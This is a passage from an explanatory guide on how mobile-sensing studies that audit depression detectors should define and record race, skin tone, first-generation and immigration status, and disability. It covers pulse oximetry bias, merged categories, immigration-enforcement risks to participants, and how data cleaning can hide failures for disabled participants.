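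An audit that pools "Black" or "Asian" participants from several countries may combine people with little in common. Even when the labels match, race may be linked to behaviour differently in each country. If a depression model fails Black students in an American city because unsafe streets keep them indoors, researchers can infer little about how well it would work for Black students in London. Researchers should use each country's own categories, compare groups within that country, and then check whether the same pattern appears in other countries. Physical measurements such as skin tone are easier to compare between countries.

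In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton, Smart and Smith-Loud (2020) go further and object to treating race as a fixed property of an individual, because institutions and social relations create racial categories and give them consequences. Race also has several dimensions, including how people identify, how others see them and what they look like. They want researchers to choose the dimension that suits the question and to justify the choice.

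This is sound advice for explaining a gap. If an audit finds that a detector misses more Black students, race doesn't explain why, and the researchers still have to investigate housing, work, policing or the sensor itself. The critique applies less to finding a gap, because self-described race can show that a system serves some people worse even when it can't show the cause. If every study chose its own dimension of race, small samples would also be harder to pool. Studies could keep most of the benefit of both approaches by asking a shared question about self-described race and adding one measure specific to the suspected cause.

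### Skin tone and the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or other body part and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the tissue absorbs. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, also absorbs some of the light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. In its Michigan sample, among patients with an apparently safe oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, blood tests found dangerously low oxygen (below 88%) in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

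The error can also affect diagnoses that rely on changes in oxygen. Doctors often count a pause in breathing towards sleep apnoea only if oxygen falls by at least 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues compared this rule with direct measurements of airflow in two American cohorts. The share of breathing events detected by airflow that met the 4% threshold was 21% lower among Black than White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. With a reduction of that size, a patient who should score 18 events an hour would score about 14, below the usual cut-off of 15 for moderate disease.

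Heart-rate-based scoring showed no comparable difference between the groups. In Black participants, it was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. This makes an undercount more plausible than milder disease. But the comparison was by race, and oxygen can fall by different amounts for other reasons, such as body weight or the length of each pause. Researchers would need to measure pigment before attributing the whole difference to it.

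Using race as a stand-in for skin tone also makes a problem harder to detect. Suppose a sensor gives dangerous readings for 12% of people with dark skin and 4% of people with lighter skin, whatever their race. If 70% of Black participants and 10% of the others have dark skin, the rates are 9.6% for Black participants and 4.8% for the others. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8, so an audit with equal-sized groups would need about two and a half times as many people to detect it.

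### How to measure skin tone

Dermatologists have long used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. Thomas Fitzpatrick developed it in the 1970s to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment, so it classifies skin mainly by how easily it burns and tans. It began with types for White patients, and the types for brown and black skin came later. The scale measures the wrong property for a sensor that responds to colour, and it makes too few distinctions among darker tones.

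The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades from light to dark. A participant or researcher picks the shade closest to the participant's skin. The scale is cheap and covers dark skin better, but the choice of shade depends on the lighting, the screen or printed card, and the person judging.

Instruments reduce that subjectivity. A colorimeter or spectrophotometer measures reflected light and reports lightness (L*, from 0 to 100) and a yellow–blue value (b*). Researchers combine them into the individual typology angle:

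ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Higher angles mean lighter skin. With a b* of 15, an L* of 65 gives an angle of 45°, which falls in the usual band for light skin, and an L* of 35 gives −45°, which falls in the band for dark skin. A sensing study should take the reading close to where the device sits, since a forehead may be darker than a wrist. A long study should repeat the reading because people tan.

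A sensing study should record more than skin pigment. *Pulse Oximeters*, the US Food and Drug Administration's account of its work on these devices, also lists poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, smoking and nail polish as influences on accuracy. If researchers tested one group mostly in winter, for example, cold hands could make accuracy appear to differ by skin tone.

### What the regulator asks for

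The first reports that oximeters performed poorly on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA's 2013 guidance nevertheless suggested testing as few as ten people, of whom two had to have dark skin, and two people are too few to show much about how often a device fails.

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft replacement. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft recommends more participants and a combination of subjective and objective measurements, with the Monk scale as the subjective one. Manufacturers whose existing devices pass could say so on the label, and the FDA also proposed publishing a list of those devices (Undark, 2025). That would help researchers choose a device before recruiting participants. Michael Lipnick and other specialists welcomed the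 draft in a JAMA Network journal, but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless refined.

The FDA still described the guidance as a draft in June 2026. It marked the document "not for implementation", and the recommendations would not bind manufacturers even in final form. Comments closed in March 2025, and the agency aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the close of comments, according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. A decision as late as March 2028 would fit that timetable.

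Even a final version of the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters would leave out many of the devices that sensing studies use. The draft does not cover general wellness products, which the FDA does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A watch that shows blood oxygen for fitness could be one of these products. Researchers who use such a watch will have to test it across skin tones themselves or find someone who has.

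### When merged categories hide the problem

Careful questions about gender and race achieve little if the analysis merges the answers into broad groups. In the campus audit, Zhang and colleagues combined women, transgender students and genderqueer students into a "non-male" group to compare with men. A transgender man could therefore count as non-male even though he describes himself as a man. They also combined Black, Asian, Latinx and biracial students into a "non-white" group.

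The groups were presumably merged because some were tiny, but a merged result mostly describes the largest group. If 57 of 60 depressed non-male students are women, failing to detect depression in all three of the others, rather than in none, would raise the merged group's miss rate by only five percentage points.

Merging groups can also make gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows an invented audit in which a detector works better for Asian students than for White students, and much worse for Black students.

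| | Depressed students | Missed by the detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Asian | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Black | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All non-White | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The comparison of White with non-White students finds no gap, but a standard test of Black against White students gives a p-value of about 0.02. Merging the non-White students into one group therefore hides evidence of a problem.

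The merged result also depends on who enrols. At another university with 20 depressed Asian students and 60 depressed Black students, the same detector would miss 40 of the 80 non-White students, or 50%. The detector would look fair at one university and badly biased at the other, although its miss rate for each group would be the same at both.

The campus audit had too few Black students to judge whether the system was fair to them, so their result would have been inconclusive even if the groups had been split. Researchers can still report the comparison they were able to make under an accurate name, such as "White and mostly Asian students", rather than one that implies a finding about everyone who is not White.

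If an audit has to merge groups, researchers should group people by the suspected cause of the errors. It makes sense to combine people with similar skin tones, whatever their race, when auditing an optical sensor, and people who work nights when auditing a depression model whose errors seem to come from night work. Researchers can do this only if they recorded skin tone or work schedule and kept the original answers.

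## How should first-generation and immigration status be defined, asked and protected?

"First-generation" can describe a student whose parents did not finish college, a person who moved to a new country, or that person's child. None of these is the same as legal immigration status, which is a person's right to be in the country. A researcher who confuses them may audit the wrong group, or put participants at risk by asking about legal status unnecessarily.

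Demographers usually call people who moved to a country the first immigrant generation, and their children born there the second. In GLOBEM, Xu and colleagues instead call students born abroad "immigrants" and the children of immigrants the "first generation". The table applies both systems to four invented students.

| Student | First-generation student? | Usual immigrant generation | GLOBEM label | Legal status |
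|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Seoul, parents have degrees, came for college | No | First | Immigrant | Probably a student visa |
| Born in Mexico, arrived aged two, parents left school at 15 | Yes | First | Immigrant | Could be anything from citizen to no authorisation |
| Born in Texas, parents came from Vietnam and have no degrees | Yes | Second | First generation | Citizen |
| Born in Ohio, as were her grandparents, parents have no degrees | Yes | Third or later | Third generation | Citizen |

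*Loneliness and well-being in Finnish immigrants* (2025), a public dataset from watches, rings and phones, describes its 39 participants as "first-generation immigrants", apparently in the usual sense of people who immigrated themselves. Pooling the "first generation" records from the two datasets would combine people who moved to Finland with Americans whose parents moved to the United States.

GLOBEM's categories also overlap. A student who immigrated with her parents fits the first two definitions, and a student with one immigrant parent may fit two as well. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking separately where the student and each parent were born and naming the data columns "born abroad" and "parent born abroad".

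### Who counts as a first-generation student?

Definitions of first-generation status differ on how much education a parent can have, and on whether one educated parent is enough to disqualify the student. The federal definition, which governs the TRIO support programmes, covers students whose parents did not complete a bachelor's degree. If only one parent raised the student, only that parent counts. The Institute for Higher Education Policy's *Who is Included When We Say First-Generation?* puts 54% of American undergraduates in this group. California's community colleges count only students whose parents never enrolled in education beyond high school, a definition that would cover 22% of undergraduates nationally.

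Universities also set their own definitions of first-generation status. Some exclude a student if a parent ever enrolled in a single college course, according to FirstGen Forward's *Defining First Generation*. Others include students whose parents earned a four-year degree abroad, so the same student may be first-generation at one university and not at another. Departments within one university can also use different definitions.

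Toutkoushian, Stollberg and Slaton (2018), in *Talking 'Bout My Generation*, compared eight definitions of "first-generation" using a national sample of tenth-graders from 2002 whom researchers followed until 2012. They tested how each definition related to taking an entrance exam, applying to college and enrolling. Between 22% and 77% of the students could qualify as first-generation, depending on the definition, according to *Toutkoushian Consulted for Definition of "First-Generation"* (University of Georgia Institute of Higher Education). The highest figures presumably come from definitions that require only one parent without a degree. Toutkoushian, May-Trifiletti and Clayton (2019), in *From "First in Family" to "First to Finish"*, later examined how the definition used relates to graduation rates.

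The choice of definition can determine whether an audit detects a gap. Suppose a detector misses 50% of depressed students whose parents never enrolled in college, and 30% of all other depressed students. Under the narrow definition, the gap is 20 points, and an audit needs about 690 participants to detect it, on the assumptions used earlier. Under the federal definition, more than half of the first-generation group are students with the 30% miss rate. The group's overall miss rate therefore falls to 38%, the gap shrinks to eight points, and the audit needs about 2,600 participants.

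The narrow definition can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If the detector did badly for all students whose parents lack a bachelor's degree, the narrow definition would put many of them in the comparison group, and a 20-point gap would look like a 12-point gap.

Researchers should therefore record the facts and apply the definition afterwards. They can ask for the highest level of education that each parent or guardian completed, with "some college, no degree" and "two-year degree" as separate options. They can also ask whether any degree came from another country. "Don't know" should be an option, since some students don't know their parents' education. These answers fit any of the common definitions, so other teams can pool them. The team should still choose its main definition before looking at the results, because trying eight definitions gives up to a 34% chance of at least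 one false alarm, though somewhat less in practice because the groups overlap.

### How parents' education could affect a phone log

If a depression detector works poorly for first-generation students, the likely reasons are circumstances associated with having less family money or living closer to family, such as paid work, long commutes and looking after siblings.

The features in GLOBEM show how this could happen. The software defines "home" as the place a student visits most between 8 pm and 8 am. If a student works nights in a warehouse, the software may label the warehouse as her home and count her shifts as time at home. Xu and colleagues also measured time at places for living, study, exercise and relaxation, but list no category for paid work, so a shift in a café might count as leisure. Short sleep and frequent phone unlocking at night correlated most strongly with depression, but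 a student who closes a restaurant at midnight may have both without being depressed.

These explanations overlap with income and race. About three-quarters of first-generation students had household incomes below $50,000, according to a 2017 US Department of Education report cited in FirstGen Forward's *Two Steps at a Time*. The same page says that about a quarter of all college students are first-generation, so the income figure probably describes the narrow group rather than the 54% of students who meet the federal definition. In the department's data, 27% of first-generation students were Hispanic, compared with 9% of other students.

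As with gender and race, a study should also record what might explain a gap, such as weekly hours of paid work, usual shift times, commuting time and whether the student lives with family. These are closer to the likely cause than first-generation status is, and few people would mind giving them. If the gap disappears among students who work similar hours, the developer knows to fix how the detector handles shift work. The study should still report the unadjusted gap, because first-generation students would get worse predictions until the detector was fixed.

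### What each immigration question can explain

Immigration affects sensed behaviour in more ways than parents' education does. An international student may unlock her phone at two in the morning to call her parents in Shanghai, and a detector could mistakenly classify this as a symptom. If she calls through a messaging app, the phone's call log may be empty, which makes her look isolated. Someone who answers a depression questionnaire in a second language may misunderstand a question, making the label used as ground truth wrong. Staying indoors for fear of arrest produces the same location record as staying indoors because of depression, and a student who fears arrest may well also be depressed.

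The table gives a rough judgement of what each question could explain and how much danger it adds for people in the United States.

| Question | What it could explain | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad? | Family in other time zones, different ways of describing distress | Moderate, and higher if the record names the country |
| Parents born abroad? | Family duties, language at home | Low for the student, though it may point to her parents |
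| Years in the country | Unsettled routines after arrival | Low in broad bands, higher as an exact date |
| Most comfortable language | Misread questionnaires, errors in speech or text models | Low |
| Citizenship | Access to jobs, loans and benefits | High for non-citizens |
| Visa type | Limits on paid work, long trips home | High, since few students may hold a given visa |
| Authorisation to stay | Fear, avoided places, informal work | Severe |

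Time, language and birthplace account for most of the plausible technical failures and are much less dangerous than the last three rows. Birthplace is a weak clue to legal status because only about a quarter of foreign-born US residents lack authorisation. Legal categories are a poor guide to danger. EU law, for example, gives special protection to ethnic origin but does not list immigration status.

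Answers become more dangerous in combination. A student who reports that she isn't a citizen and has no green card or visa has effectively disclosed that she is undocumented, even if no question used the word. Answering "no" to "Are you eligible for federal student aid?" can also suggest this. Researchers should check what the answers to the whole questionnaire reveal together, including answers to questions added to measure finances or work.

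### Government records and immigration enforcement

In 2025 US immigration officers began to obtain information people had given to pay taxes or get healthcare. Many undocumented immigrants file tax returns, which federal law keeps confidential except under strict conditions. That July the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people, as Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code.

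A district court blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE under their agreement in November 2025, and a unanimous appeals panel in Washington upheld the block on 8 September 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The IRS had already shared 47,289 records by the first ruling. The appeals decision is also preliminary, and the panel found that the arrangement likely violates the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). In a separate case, appeals judges in Boston suggested that the government's argument could expose nearly anyone's tax returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

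The courts have been less protective of data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A group of states sued after federal officials gave enrollees' records to immigration authorities in June 2025, and a judge in California blocked the sharing that August. In December he let ICE obtain basic details, such as addresses, of people without lawful status, but barred it from obtaining medical information or the records of citizens and permanent residents in the states that sued. According to Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, court filings later showed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data on millions of people with ICE, which passed it to the data company Palantir.

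Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that a federal judge in California has told 22 states and the government to agree on what his order covers. He was unsure how it should apply to people with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which temporarily shields some people who came to the country as children from deportation. A questionnaire with boxes for "legal" and "illegal" will not resolve how to classify DACA recipients when a federal judge is unsure.

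International students faced a different problem, because the government already held their records. In spring 2025 ICE terminated the electronic records of more than 4,700 of them after checking students' names against a crime database. Some had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offence. Judges in many states intervened, and the government restored the records in late April. In May a federal judge in California barred the government from arresting students on the basis of the terminations while the case continued. A status that a study recorded in March could therefore have been out of date in April and accurate again by May.

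Two other events that year are more relevant to campus sensing. In July, the Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed Harvard for records about its international students. In September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. Location data can reveal who attended a protest, even if researchers collected it for another purpose.

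### How a study could lead officers to a participant

A university might keep two files, one containing a participant's code and her answer "no authorisation to stay", and the other containing the same code and ten weeks of her phone locations. An officer could find her without knowing her name, because her night-time locations show the building where she sleeps, her weekday locations show where she works, and the times show when she leaves. By comparison, the IRS had only last known addresses, some of which must have been years out of date.

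ICE can issue an administrative subpoena without a judge's approval. The university can refuse to comply until a court orders it to, but an administrative employee who doesn't know that might hand over the files. A criminal investigator could also seek a court subpoena or a search warrant.

A court may override a researcher's promise of confidentiality. Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed the recordings on behalf of British authorities, and American courts ordered the college to hand some of them over.

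ICE has also bought phone location data from commercial brokers, but those data don't normally identify which phones belong to undocumented people. A study that records legal status creates that link, so even a small one could add to what officers can already get.

GLOBEM's public release has more safeguards than the two files in this example. Xu and colleagues published daily features instead of coordinates, restricted access to approved users and shifted the dates by random numbers of weeks. The participant file they describe includes phone type but not immigrant background. These steps protect participants from people who download the data, but they would not help if officers demanded the original files from a university that had kept them.

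There is no well-known case of immigration officers obtaining data from a sensing study. The risk to any one participant is probably small, but the harm could be detention or deportation, and a later ruling in her favour might not undo it.

### What a Certificate of Confidentiality protects

A Certificate of Confidentiality is the main American protection against such demands. Under a certificate, researchers can't disclose identifiable, sensitive information about a participant in any federal, state or local legal proceeding, and courts can't admit it as evidence, unless the participant consents. Information counts as identifiable if there is even a very small risk that combining it with other sources would reveal who someone is, so the protection should cover detailed location traces without names.

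Since 2017 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has automatically issued Certificates of Confidentiality for research it funds that collects identifiable, sensitive information. Other researchers have to apply, and the NIH can refuse. A campus study funded by the National Science Foundation or the university itself may therefore have no certificate unless its researchers applied for one.

| Event | Does the certificate protect the participant? |
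|---|---|
| ICE subpoenas the research team | Yes, the team must refuse |
| Another research team receives a copy of the data | Yes, the same duties bind the new team |
| A law requires researchers to report something outside a legal proceeding | No |
| The funding agency audits the project | Not from the auditors |
| Officers demand her account data from the maker of her watch | No |
| Officers search her phone | No |
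| Someone steals or leaks the files | No |

The certificate does not bind device makers, and this gap matters most in sensing studies. In GLOBEM, students wore Fitbits, whose maker also receives data. A study could secure all its own files and still leave a record with that company. The exception for reporting laws is a future risk, because Congress or a state could pass a law requiring researchers to report legal status.

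Courts have rarely tested certificates. An encouraging but old ruling came in 1973, when New York's highest court let the director of a methadone programme withhold photographs of patients from the police under an earlier version of the protection. Tax returns also had strong legal protection in 2025, but the IRS shared more than 47,000 records before a court stopped it. A university is at least a separate institution with its own lawyers, and it can refuse a request before releasing any data. Researchers should apply for a certificate, but design the study knowing that the certificate might not protect the data.

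### Should a study ever record legal status?

The main reason not to record immigration status is the size of the harm if it were disclosed. Leaving it out of the file is the most dependable safeguard. The answer also goes out of date, as it did for the students whose records ICE terminated and then restored. And in most studies it would be useless, because too few participants would be undocumented. Undocumented students make up around 2% of American college students by most estimates, or about four people in a sample of 200. On the assumptions used earlier, an audit would need about 6,200 participants to detect a 20-point gap for them, compared with about 640 for students born abroad if the immigrant share matched GLOBEM's.

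Supporters of recording legal status reply that leaving it out hides the people with most to lose. There is good evidence that legal status affects mental health. *Protecting unauthorized immigrant mothers improves their children's mental health* (Hainmueller, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) compared mothers in Oregon born just before and just after the cut-off date for DACA. Diagnoses of anxiety and adjustment disorders were about half as common among the children of eligible mothers. If a detector failed undocumented students but no study recorded their status, its developer could truthfully say that no audit had found a problem.

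Hainmueller and colleagues did that research without asking anyone about legal status. They used records of emergency Medicaid, which covers people whose immigration status bars them from the full programme. Their valuable work also shows how much a health record can reveal about status. ICE later sought Medicaid data for immigration enforcement.

The reply justifies studying undocumented people, but not storing their immigration status with their location data. Researchers could interview undocumented students about their routines, then check whether the detector relies on behaviour that fear or informal work would change. They could also run a separate anonymous survey that collects no sensor data. *In the Shadows of the Ivory Tower* (2015) surveyed 909 undocumented undergraduates, and more than a quarter of the men and a third of the women scored above a clinical cut-off for anxiety. Randomised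 response, in which chance partly determines each answer so that no answer proves a participant's status, lowers the danger but requires an even larger sample.

A sensing study in the United States should therefore not record legal status in any form that someone could link to a participant. The exception might be a very large study run with an organisation that undocumented people trust, in which the researchers never receive the individual answers. Researchers should be nearly as cautious about recording citizenship and visa type. Collecting this data could be easier to justify in a country where immigration enforcement is less aggressive, but the files may still exist when a government with stricter policies takes power.

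### Do immigration questions drive people away?

Evidence on whether asking about citizenship lowers response rates is mixed, and most of it is from before 2025. In 2019 the US Census Bureau randomly assigned about 480,000 households to receive a form with or without a citizenship question. The response rate was 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, and the overall difference was not significant. However, response rates were lower with the question in some areas with many non-citizens or Hispanic residents.

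*Estimating the Effect of Asking About Citizenship on the U.S. Census* (Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) found a larger effect in an experiment with about 9,000 people. Those who saw a citizenship question skipped more of the other questions, particularly if they were Hispanic, and reported fewer Hispanic members of their households. Leaving people out is more worrying for an audit than a refusal, because the form still looks complete.

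Bachmeier, Van Hook and Bean (2014), in *Can We Measure Immigrants' Legal Status?*, found that immigrants skipped questions about legal status no more often than questions about birthplace or year of arrival. But this comparison excludes people who avoided the survey altogether. GLOBEM's few blank answers on family migration suggest that students are willing to answer a question about ancestry, but they are a poor guide to how students would react to one about visas.

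None of these surveys involved carrying a tracking app for ten weeks, and all of them predate the transfers of tax and Medicaid data, so deterrence is probably stronger today. A researcher could measure it by mentioning the question in the study description for only half of the potential recruits and comparing how many in each half enrol.

Asking about legal status can deter immigrants from joining a study, which also distorts the safer comparison by birthplace. Suppose a study would have included 100 depressed immigrant students, 20 of them with insecure legal status. The detector misses 60% of those 20, but only 30% of the other 80 and 30% of depressed students born in the country. The miss rate for all 100 immigrants is 36%. If a question about visas drives away 15 of the 20, the audit will report 32%, and most of the gap between immigrants and students born in the country will disappear.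 Asking about status can therefore hide the detector's failures on students with insecure status, as not asking can.

### Working with undocumented participants

Researchers who interview undocumented people usually try to avoid creating a record that links a name to an immigration status. They recruit through organisations that participants already trust, use pseudonyms from the start, and remove employers and place names from transcripts. American research rules let an ethics board waive the signed consent form, so that participants can agree aloud, if the form would be the only record linking them to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality.

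These practices are only partly suited to sensing studies. Oral consent keeps a participant's name out of the files, but the phone still records where they sleep. A study that may include undocumented students should convert locations into features on the phone and never upload the coordinates, even if this rules out some later analyses. It should also avoid recruiting only immigrants, or only undocumented people, under a title that reveals this. Everyone in the Finnish dataset is an immigrant, so anyone who recognised a participant would know that person was an immigrant without reading a questionnaire.

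Paying participants can reveal their immigration status even if researchers never ask about it. GLOBEM paid students up to $245 a year, and universities often ask for a Social Security number before paying that much. Many undocumented students don't have one and may drop out when asked for it. For students on visas, the university may have to withhold tax and report the payment to the IRS on a form reserved for foreign recipients. The finance office would then hold a list of participants that partly reveals their status. Before recruiting anyone, a team should agree with that office on a way to pay people without creating such a list.

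## How should a sensing study record disability?

A sensing study should separately record what a participant has difficulty doing, whether she considers herself disabled, and which aids or conditions could change the sensor readings. A single yes-or-no question about disability groups together people whose phones and watches make different kinds of errors. Who answers yes also depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

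### Four ways to ask

Functional questions ask what a person can do. The best-known set comes from the Washington Group (2020), a United Nations group that develops disability statistics. Its six questions cover seeing (with glasses, if worn), hearing (with a hearing aid, if used), walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. Each has four answers: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, and cannot do it at all. A person counts as disabled if she reports at least "a lot of difficulty" with any of the six. The questions don't use the word "disability", because people understand it differently and some attach shame to it.

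A second approach is to ask about diagnoses. These may help explain a sensor error, but they reveal little about functioning, since one person with arthritis may struggle to walk while another barely notices it. Whether someone has a diagnosis also depends on their access to a specialist. *Invisible Needs and Uneven Recognition*, a study of autism support at British universities, found that 50% of the universities counted students with a formal autism diagnosis, 16% counted students seeking one, and 7% counted students who identified as autistic without one.

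Researchers can also count people who use accommodations, such as extra time in exams. Universities already record who receives accommodations, but these records leave out most disabled students. According to NCES's *Use of Supports Among Students With Disabilities and Special Needs in College* (2022), only 37% of American students who reported a current disability had told their college. Of those who had, 85% at four-year colleges and 57% at two-year colleges received accommodations. An audit using these records would miss roughly seven in ten disabled students at a four-year college.

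The fourth approach is self-identification, with a question such as "Do you consider yourself to be a person with a disability?" The table shows all four approaches applied to two invented students, neither of whom thinks of herself as disabled. One has arthritis, finds stairs very hard and has never told her university. The other has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), has some difficulty concentrating and gets extra exam time.

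| Measure | Student with arthritis | Student with ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Group questions | Disabled | Not disabled |
| Diagnosis | Disabled | Disabled |
| Accommodations | Not disabled | Disabled |
| Self-identification | Not disabled | Not disabled |

Each measure gives a different result for this pair. If a depression detector relies on step counts, the arthritis is the more likely source of error, but an audit based on accommodations or self-identification would put the student who has it in the comparison group.

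### How little the measures overlap

Real surveys show the same problem. In *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, Rennane and Morris (2025) linked the answers that 7,950 American adults gave to three sets of questions in 2023. These were the Washington Group questions, self-identification, and the six questions in the American Community Survey (the ACS-6), which cover similar difficulties to the Washington Group questions but require a yes or no. The percentages below are shares of all adults. The "functional only" column is calculated from the others.

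| Functional questions | Functional and self-identified | Functional only | Self-identified only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Group | 6.6% | About 3% | 11% | 21% |
| ACS-6 | 11.9% | About 8% | 5.8% | 26% |

Fewer than a third of the people counted as disabled by either the Washington Group questions or self-identification were counted by both. Two auditors who used the same sensor data but different disability questions could therefore report on mostly different people.

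The choice of definition also changes the makeup of the disabled group. Among people who met at least one definition, women, Hispanic people and people with jobs were less likely to identify themselves as disabled, while LGBTQIA+ people and people with degrees were more likely to. People who met both definitions had the worst health and the lowest incomes. An audit that required both would test the detector on the people with the greatest needs, but would leave the many people who met only one in the comparison group.

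The Washington Group's cut-off accounts for much of the disagreement. In *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability*, Hall, Kurth and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,164 working-age adults who reported a condition or disability that affected their daily lives. The Washington Group questions missed 43.1% of them, including 58.7% of those whose main disability was a mental illness. The ACS-6 missed 19.5%. When the researchers also counted "some difficulty", the Washington Group questions missed only 4.4%. But the study can't show how many people the lower cut-off would wrongly include, because everyone in the sample reported a condition or disability.

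In 2023 the US Census Bureau proposed replacing the ACS-6 with the Washington Group questions, but it halted the plan in February 2024 after researchers and advocates objected that the change would undercount disabled people. Without settling that dispute, a sensing study can store all four levels of each answer, apply the standard cut-off in the main analysis, and report whether a lower cut-off changes the result.

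### What the campus study recorded

GLOBEM's demographic table defines each immigrant generation but gives only a number for disability. In an earlier paper from the same campus project, *How Does COVID-19 impact Students with Disabilities and Health Concerns?*, Zhang, Nurius and colleagues (2020) explain whom they counted in a survey of 147 students from spring 2020. They included the 24 students who identified themselves as disabled. They also included anyone who rated at least eight of 33 physical symptoms as moderate or severe, because many people with exhausting chronic illnesses do not call themselves disabled. Five students met the symptom rule, one of whom had already identified as disabled, so the total was 28.

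GLOBEM reports 22 disabled students among its 137 participants that year. If those 137 were among the 147, its count could be based on self-identification, with two disabled students missing from the smaller group, or on the wider definition, with six missing.

Fourteen of the 28 students reported a vision or hearing impairment, eight a mental health condition and two a learning disability. None reported a mobility impairment, so even if 28 students had been enough for an audit, the audit could not have shown how a detector that relies on steps performs for wheelchair users. Fourteen is also a lot of vision and hearing impairments for a group of undergraduates this size, and some of these students may just have worn glasses. The Washington Group's wording avoids this confusion.

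Women made up 82% of the disabled group and 49% of the others, so an apparent disability gap could partly have been a gender gap. The small numbers justified Zhang and colleagues' decision to drop disability from their fairness audit, but a larger sample with the same yes-or-no variable would still have been hard to interpret.

### Why "disabled or not" is a weak variable

In the GLOBEM data, students with higher depression scores tended to move less, sleep less and use their phones more. The table shows how a detector that has learned these patterns might misjudge different people. These are predictions based on how the features work, and an audit would have to test them.

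| Participant | What the data may show | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Few steps on an active day | Wrongly flagged |
| Person with a hand tremor | Movement while she sits still | Depression missed |
| Blind person with a screen reader | Long phone sessions, because software reads the screen aloud | Wrongly flagged |
| Deaf person who signs over video | Almost no calls in the phone's log | Wrongly flagged |
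| Person with a full-time assistant | Another phone always nearby, which looks like company | Depression missed |

If an audit compared disabled people as one group with everyone else, opposite mistakes could cancel out, as they can when an audit merges racial groups. Even if the comparison found a gap, the developer wouldn't know what to repair, because a repair for one of the three people wouldn't help the other two. For the wheelchair user, the watch could count pushes instead of steps. A tremor is usually much faster than a walking rhythm, so software could filter it out. The screen-reader user might need a detector that gives less weight to minutes of phone use.

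Comparing people with their own past behaviour doesn't help when the tracker records almost nothing. For each feature, Xu and colleagues provide a version that subtracts the participant's own median and divides by the range between her 5th and 95th percentiles. This works for someone who walks less than others but whose steps still reflect her activity. But suppose a wheelchair user's daily count varies between 0 and 40 because of stray arm movements. A change of 20 "steps" covers half her range, so the adjustment makes this noise look like as large a change in behaviour as 5,000 steps would be for someone whose count varies by 10,000.

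Researchers should ask about things that affect the device's readings, such as whether a participant uses a wheelchair or another mobility aid, has a tremor, uses a screen reader, or mostly communicates by video or text. The answers are useful even in a study too small for a disability audit, because they show which readings not to trust. A phone app can often detect a running screen reader, but logging that without permission would disclose a disability that the participant had chosen not to mention.

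### Cleaning the data can remove disabled people

Data cleaning can remove disabled participants from a dataset before anyone calculates an error rate. Researchers often discard days with very few steps because they assume nobody was wearing the watch. That rule could delete most of a wheelchair user's data. Other rules, including GLOBEM's, remove people with too many missing surveys or sensor readings. A disabled student might have such gaps because she spent weeks in hospital, the wristband got in the way when she pushed her wheelchair, or the survey didn't work with her screen reader.

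The project also deleted the data of everyone who withdrew during the study. This respects their wishes, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether disabled students withdrew more often.

Excluding participants can make a detector look much fairer than it is. Suppose a detector misses 60% of depressed disabled students (12 of 20) and 30% of other depressed students. A data-cleaning rule then removes eight of the 20 disabled students, including seven the detector missed. Among the remaining 12, it missed five, or 42%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12 even though the detector hasn't changed.

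Researchers can count exclusions separately for each group and each rule, and run the audit with and without the excluded people. They should also report "no usable prediction" as an outcome. If a health app can't produce a prediction for someone because her data look strange, the app doesn't work for her, and an audit that excludes her won't count that failure.

Filling in missing values can also misrepresent disabled participants. Xu and colleagues replace missing values with medians when a model needs complete data. If a team uses the median of the whole sample, it may give a wheelchair user the step count of a typical walker. The filled-in values will look ordinary but won't reflect her activity.

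### When depression is itself the disability

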